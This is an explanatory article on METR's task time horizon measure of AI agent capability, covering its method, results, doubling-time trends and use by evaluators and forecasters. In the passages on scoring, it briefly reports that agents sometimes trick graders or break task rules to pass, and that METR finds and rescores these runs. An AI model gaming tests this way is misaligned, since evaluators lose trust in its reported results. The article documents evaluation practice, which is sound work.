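# Task time horizons as a shared measure for AI evaluators, forecasters and economists

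## What a task time horizon is and how it spread

A task time horizon measures an AI agent's capability as a length of human working time. An AI agent here means a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue until it submits an answer. The agent's horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a fitted curve predicts a chosen success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, perhaps half an hour, because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

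METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that independently tests leading AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI models on the same collection of 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The revised version's title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is more precise, since nearly all the tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

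Ordinary benchmarks, the fixed tests on which developers compare models, can't produce such a trend line. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts newsletter piece from spring 2025, explains that models ace each benchmark soon after it appears, someone writes a harder one, and scores on the two aren't comparable. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, wrote complex programs in one go. No single test has questions easy enough for one and hard enough for the other. Measuring tasks by how long they take people gets around this by giving very different tasks what Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls a "common currency".

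The idea predates METR's work. In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra reasoned about the length of the tasks an AI system would have to learn, and in 2023 Richard Ngo proposed grading AI systems by the time limit within which they beat most human experts. METR's contribution was to collect the data.

### From tasks to a number

METR starts by building a set of tasks. The original set, TH1, combines three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote SWAA because models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, so without very short tasks GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have had no measurable horizon.

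For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules have to be worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Each task has instructions and a program that scores the result, and METR had at least one person complete each task to confirm that it was possible.

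METR then times people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, they used outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST, these contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where the ordinary average would give two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable timing, so its researchers estimated one.

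These people had no prior context for the tasks. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would probably be quicker.

After testing people, METR tests AI agents. It connects a model to a scaffold, the program that passes it the instructions and executes its commands, and gives it the same tools the contractors had. Because models behave differently from one attempt to the next, METR runs each task several times. It used about eight runs per task in the paper and now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. Staff also look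 for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. The whole process takes one to two weeks for each model.

What remains is to turn a thousand or so successes and failures into one duration. Success falls as human time rises. In March 2025 the models of the day succeeded almost always on tasks under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, the success curve, to each agent's results:

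P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness. The fitting procedure takes t for every task and finds the H and b that best match the agent's record. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential becomes 1, and P is one half, which is why H is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), so the odds fall faster when b is larger.

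The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to place exam questions and examinees on one scale. They infer a question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, an assumption that the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since tried to relax in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### A small example

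In an invented example, an agent attempts four tasks eight times each. It succeeds in seven runs on the 15-minute task, five on the one-hour task, three on the four-hour task and one on the 16-hour task. With every run weighted equally, the best-fitting curve has an H of two hours and a b of about 0.62.

The 50% horizon is two hours. This figure comes from the curve, as no task in the example takes two hours. The same curve predicts 78% success on half-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at roughly 26 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. With b at 0.62, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little under half.

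Suppose another agent has the same two-hour H but twice the steepness. Its 80% horizon would be about 56 minutes. The two agents tie on the 50% measure, but the steeper one would be more reliable on tasks under two hours, while the shallower one would do better on very long tasks. A horizon quoted without its success rate is therefore incomplete.

Real agents look more like the shallow one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a value of b from roughly 0.54 to 0.69 in the formula above. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

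According to METR, succeeding on two-hour tasks "half the time" falls somewhere between always completing the same half of them and having an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The values so far

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31; the other times are estimates. The table gives selected 50% horizons on TH1.1. Its last column marks values from before 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

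| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | before |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | before |
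| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | after |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's page in April. The Mythos Preview figures, which METR added in May, come from a report by the news site The Decoder, as relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

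The intervals widen sharply towards the bottom of the table because the agents listed there fail too few of the tasks. METR needs many failures to locate the point where an agent fails half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to bound its horizon from above. Mythos Preview's horizon was even harder to bound, since only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November 2026. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for this update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

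These models can still be ranked even though their intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth from model to model than in the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, reached the same conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times.

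Even the trend depends somewhat on the suite. These are METR's doubling times from January 2026, all from before the correction, with the growth per year that the TH1.1 figures imply:

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

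The TH1.1 figure since 2019 uses the old suite's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not rerun those models. For models since 2023, the change of suite alone shortened the doubling time by a month. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, a later model, rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023, but none for the 89-day figure.

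### What a doubling time means

Seemingly small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Each year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. After two years at a steady pace, the horizon would have grown about 11-fold with the seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with the four-month one.

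A time horizon must double about 7.4 times to grow from one hour to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of full-time work. That would take a little over four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about two and a half years if it doubles every four. Both estimates depend on the doubling time staying constant, which is not guaranteed.

People quote different doubling times for time horizons, often without saying which period they cover. A doubling time of seven months describes the whole period since 2019, while four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, puts growth at threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

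If growth is steadily exponential, errors in measured horizons also have a limited effect on forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the blog post that launched the measure, says that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reaches any given horizon would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. A wrong doubling time does more harm because the resulting error grows with every year of extrapolation.

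### How long an agent works is a different question

The most common misreading of the time horizon is that it measures how long an AI agent can work alone. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that someone can start Claude Opus 4.6 in the evening and find it still doing useful work in the morning. METR rejects this reading in the first question it answers on its page.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent spends on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one pass what a programmer would write and rewrite. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in an hour. It might also run in a loop for three days and achieve nothing, which would not lengthen its horizon. Planning an overnight job around a 50% horizon would also overestimate the agent's reliability,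 since half the attempts fail at that task length.

It is easy to mistake the time horizon for how long an agent can work, because the chart's vertical axis is in minutes and hours and "time horizon" sounds like a description of endurance. Even careful accounts misdescribe the measure. An April 2026 New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express, introduces it by saying that people wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck, and only then correctly describes how METR logs the human's time. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI republishes the data, makes a different error by describing a model's score as the longest task it can complete. Agents complete some tasks well beyond their 50% horizon and fail some well short of it. The same page does go on to describe the curve-fitting method accurately.

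Adding up short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. The long tasks METR has in mind are hard to split up. In debugging a complex system, for instance, each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

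### From a paper to a market indicator

METR published the result on 19 March 2025 and announced it on Twitter, and the chart spread quickly. A month later OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR added both to the chart, where o3 was above the trend line. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, wrote that spring that the chart had become very popular among AI forecasters and had reached the Financial Times. He thought the chart rested on a flawed premise. He considered the technical paper mostly responsible in presenting the result, but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left out its qualifications. Second Thoughts was already correcting readers who took the study to mean that AI would replace most remote workers within five years.

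Forecasters began using the measure almost at once. That same year, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose office is one floor above METR's, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that included a projection on a METR-style scale of task length. In *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique from January 2026, Witkin writes that the group has since called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin also cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's chart.

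By October 2025, time horizons were appearing in official advice. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) introduced an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Their evidence for governments included the growth of the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year.

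The measure then spread to investors. The New York Times article, as republished by The Indian Express, describes Wall Street and the AI industry studying each new point on the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their scores, and it repeats, half-seriously, the suggestion that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. It also notes that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, although people cite it on both subjects.

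AI companies have also begun to describe their own systems by how long a person would need to do the same tasks, which was unusual before 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The report groups tasks by human time but does not fit a METR-style horizon.

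Four groups now rely on the horizon for different purposes. Evaluators such as METR use it to track how fast AI capability is growing. Forecasters extrapolate its trend to estimate when AI research will be automated. Economists are more likely to ask what an agent's successes and failures cost compared with a worker's wage, so they treat the horizon as one input among several. Policymakers mostly want to know how soon they need to act.

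## How evaluators read it: a measure of how fast AI capability grows

METR measures time horizons mainly to anticipate dangerous abilities. An agent that can do long, difficult work without human direction could also do harmful work that way. METR can't test every model, so it tends to prioritize evaluations relevant to these autonomy risks.

METR worries most about the automation of AI research. If agents could do most of the work of building better agents, AI might improve faster than people could test it. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important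 evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. Companies also decide how much access METR gets, and critics ask how a nonprofit that relies on Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on the company.

Outsiders can check time horizons more easily, because METR computes them for public models and publishes its analysis code and raw data. But it keeps many of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

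The horizon also gives evaluators a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, in units everyone knows. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls measuring difficulty by the time humans need the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. She now works at METR, so hers is an insider's view. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, is more exact in a January 2026 METR note, where he describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labor excludes work that could be divided among many people.

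### Why the trend matters more than the level

Kwa wrote his note because he thought many people overstated the precision of METR's measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. He still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and by 2030 as the date when a straight extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon. He considers both more important than the exact horizon of any model.

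Some simple mathematics supports him. Suppose METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, c. Every horizon would then be too long by that factor as well, and on a logarithmic scale the error becomes a constant:

log₂(c · H) = log₂ c + log₂ H

The trend line moves up by log₂ c and its slope stays the same. Since the slope determines the doubling time, an error that affects all tasks equally changes the estimate of how capable a model is, but not the estimate of how fast models are improving.

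In ErnestScribbler's independent reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Errors that change with task length are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. METR has timed people on most of its short tasks but has only estimated how long people would take on most of its long ones. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

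If METR overestimates how long the longer tasks take, recent growth could look faster than it is. On TH1.1, the 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true figure for five-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would really be two hours and 40 minutes, and the doubling time would be 6.4 months. The apparent acceleration would almost vanish. The same error would make little difference to the trend since 2019, because horizons have doubled at least a dozen times in that period. The long-run trend therefore has much firmer support than the claim that growth has recently sped up.

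The bias could also lead METR to understate growth. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Kwa is less worried about the short end of the scale. He says the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But a line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a doubling time of 5.6 months in the first case and seven months in the second. METR's fit uses many models between those two, so a single early value has less influence on it.

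For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off, because the data showed no sign of a slowdown. Without a slowdown to fit, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it doesn't show that growth will never level off.

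### What one model's horizon does not mean

Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. METR first announced a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, measured on TH1, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. To get this interval, METR repeatedly draws a new random sample from its results and fits the curve again, then takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

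Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. News coverage of new records is often about differences of this size or not much larger.

The level also depends on conventions that METR could reasonably have set differently. If METR used the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean, the averages would rise by about 25%. If it hired top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, the times would fall. Kwa defends METR's conventions as reasonable but thinks keeping them consistent matters more than which ones METR chose.

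An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work. The contractors METR timed were new to their tasks, and METR thinks an expert in familiar surroundings would probably finish sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. According to the original paper, a program can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few require an agent to economize on a scarce resource or penalize a mistake severely. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges their work as a whole.

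The horizon also doesn't justify handing every shorter task to an agent. For some tasks, automation is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure would be costly or hard to notice. With the steepness of 0.62 from the earlier invented example, METR's formula predicts 98% success only on tasks about 78 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or less than eight minutes for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

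Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. Kwa expects an agent that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, which will take a person longer to sort out. To estimate how much a given horizon speeds up research, someone would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code themselves. He thinks that would take much richer data, such as screen recordings.

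### The trouble with high success rates

METR's 80% horizons warrant more caution than its 50% horizons. The success curve has only two adjustable numbers, H and b, so it can't fit short tasks and long tasks separately. As a result, improving on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, even if the agent hasn't got worse at anything.

The invented agent from the earlier example shows how this happens. Its 50% horizon was two hours and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes. Suppose a previous version had the same results on the two shorter tasks but one fewer success on each of the four-hour and 16-hour tasks. That version would have a 50% horizon of 83 minutes and an 80% horizon of 29 minutes. The new version is better on long tasks and just as good on short ones, yet its 80% horizon is three minutes shorter. Fitting the extra successes on long tasks flattened the curve, which lowered it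 at the short end.

Claude Opus 4.5 may be a real case of a model becoming more reliable on short tasks without its 80% horizon showing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks, which may be right instead. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates. METR has not used one, partly because it has too few tasks to fit it well and partly because it wanted the method to be easy to understand.

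A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If broken tasks kept even perfect agents from scoring above 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software, so evaluators needed to know whether the trend holds elsewhere. In a follow-up study, METR applied the same method to other domains and compared the horizons. Because the method stayed the same, METR could separate how capable AI is in a domain from how fast it is improving there.

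METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across domains, but the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. In visual computer use, where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. With a gap of that size, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use.

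A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, visual computer use would trail software by about two years. If they doubled every seven months, it would trail by three to four years. This assumes that both horizons grow at exactly the same rate, but METR claims only that the trends are similar.

Horizons are also shorter for physical work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. "AI has a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete, because it specifies neither the kind of work nor the success rate.

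The method may not work at all on some collections of tasks, because it can't fit a meaningful success curve without some relationship between human time and success. OpenAI built its SWE-Lancer benchmark from paid freelance programming jobs. It found that a job's price, which should be a decent proxy for the hours it takes an engineer, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

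### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

The tasks behind the first horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes. Tasks of that length were enough in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about one hour. Building tasks and paying people to attempt them is very expensive, and Kwa says the team did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result. By January 2026 he was worried that METR lacked tasks longer than two hours for testing future models.

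TH1.1 was METR's first remedy. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR left out 19 of the 33 models that already had a horizon estimate because companies had withdrawn them, they needed a substantially different scaffold, or they had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend.

Three weeks after releasing the new suite, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already close to the suite's limit. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, according to Cotra, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

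In mid-January, Cotra published a median forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. She did not take the new 12-hour estimate literally, but was persuaded by the number of long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved and by examples outside the suite, in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler. These projects would take a person weeks or months, although the agents did not complete them perfectly. Her reasoning shows that when nearly all of a suite's tasks have been solved, evaluators can still learn from the list of solved tasks, even if the fitted horizon is uninformative.

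The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from about five to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated in early 2026 or the jump was a statistical artifact.

Claude Mythos Preview made the problem worse in May, because METR could give only a lower bound for its horizon. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of argument about the result on Twitter, where one enthusiastic poster suggested that AI was "taking off". A lower bound can't support that claim, because it doesn't show how steeply the trend is rising.

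Scoring decisions also matter more for the longest tasks in a suite. Agents sometimes break the rules of a task to get a passing score, and METR has to decide how to count those runs. If METR found that the invented agent had cheated in two of its 32 runs (its only success on the 16-hour task and one of its successes on the four-hour task), the agent's 50% horizon would fall from two hours to 83 minutes. METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword and with language models, and several people then review the runs it finds.

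After Mythos Preview, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models with no published horizon. It attributes such gaps to limited capacity and its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. It also warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A flat stretch on the chart could mean that METR hasn't measured the newest models rather than that progress has stopped.

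### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the ceiling with a new task suite, TH2, which it presented on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues focused the update on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development, the risk that METR had just studied at Anthropic. In their title, they describe these abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The much longer tasks in TH2 have estimated lengths, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article from MIT Technology Review. Estimates make such long tasks practical to use, but they also make Cunningham's concern more pressing. If METR's estimates become less accurate as tasks get longer, so will its measured trend.

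METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. Adding longer tasks had not revealed a slowdown. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment, which METR included because automating AI research would also require judgment.

In one such task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

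The models have improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be above METR's bar and still be of no use to its staff. Either way, evaluators can't calculate a doubling time from verbal ratings.

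The way companies train their models plausibly explains the gap between checkable work and judgment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America explains.

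METR's suites consist mainly of tasks that suit this training. Kwa pointed out in January that anything a program can grade can also become a training exercise, and that AI companies train their models extensively on such exercises. He thinks it would be hard for METR to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own exercises. The trend on gradable tasks may therefore show how fast AI improves where improvement is easiest.

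OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough comparison with real research work. Two days before METR's update, the company reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

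As an illustration, these success rates can be put into METR's formula by assuming that every task in a group has the length at the group's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The 50% horizon would then be about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and a change in what employees asked the agents to do could distort it. It suggests a horizon far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview, another company's model, but growth that is not much slower than METR's. The same pattern appeared in METR's comparison of domains, where horizons differed much more than their growth rates did.

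Evaluators can't yet take even that much reassurance from results on judgment tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often works on the limits of AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious limitation for evaluators who want advance warning of automated AI research, because that work includes choosing what to study and recognizing a good result.

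## How forecasters read it: a way to date automated AI research

Forecasters try to predict when the automated coder will arrive, a milestone on the way to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Getting from METR's chart to a date takes three choices: a starting horizon, a growth law, and the horizon at which the milestone counts as reached. As an illustration, take the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, assume steady doublings, and set the milestone at a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

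log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 15 months to reach a work-month, which puts the date around May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it takes almost 27 months, until around April 2028.

The starting horizon affects the forecast date least. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, one more doubling is needed, which makes the date four or seven months later, depending on the doubling time.

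A later result allows a rough check of these growth rates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a time horizon of about a work week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours, seven months of growth gives 40 hours if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 hours if it doubles every seven, so the faster rate came closer to the reported result. But METR had changed its task suite in between, and seven months is a short test of a method people use to forecast years ahead.

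The milestone is harder to choose, because nobody knows how long a horizon an agent needs before it can replace a company's programmers. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels about future events, asked its panels to forecast the 80% horizon itself. Such a forecast can be scored without agreement on what an automated coder needs, but it doesn't predict when one will arrive.

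### When each doubling is faster than the last

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under superexponential growth, each one takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. The time needed for n doublings is

4 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 becomes infinite in June 2029.

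A 50% horizon is finite only because an agent's success rate eventually falls below half as tasks get longer. If an agent were as reliable on a ten-year project as on a ten-day one, its success rate would never fall below half and its horizon would be infinite. People who expect AI to handle work of any length therefore have a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than steady doubling at some point.

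Time horizons may also double faster as they grow because each doubling may require fewer new skills. An agent that can work through a one-year project must already be able to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes. It may need few additional skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may have required several. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up research, even if each doubling required as much research as the one before. *metr time horizons now 10x year* lists better scaffolds and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as other possible causes.

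The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's contractors failed almost half of their attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. An AI system could therefore match them with a long but finite horizon.

The table shows how much the growth law matters, again with a starting 50% horizon of 12 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| 50% horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | First takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
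|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| One work-year | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months | 22 months |
| Three work-years | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months | 24 months |
| A hundred work-years | 14.0 | 56 months | 98 months | 31 months |

Superexponential growth hardly changes the forecast for a horizon of one work-month, but it changes the forecasts for longer horizons much more. It also makes the choice of milestone less important, since the dates for one work-year and a hundred work-years are only nine months apart in the last column.

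Forecasters can't tell from recent data how quickly the doubling time is shrinking. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in October 2032. If each takes 15% less, that happens in April 2028. But the first three doublings would take 11.4 months at 5% and 10.3 months at 15%, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect a difference of about a month.

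The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to the copy of his note on Longterm Wiki. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

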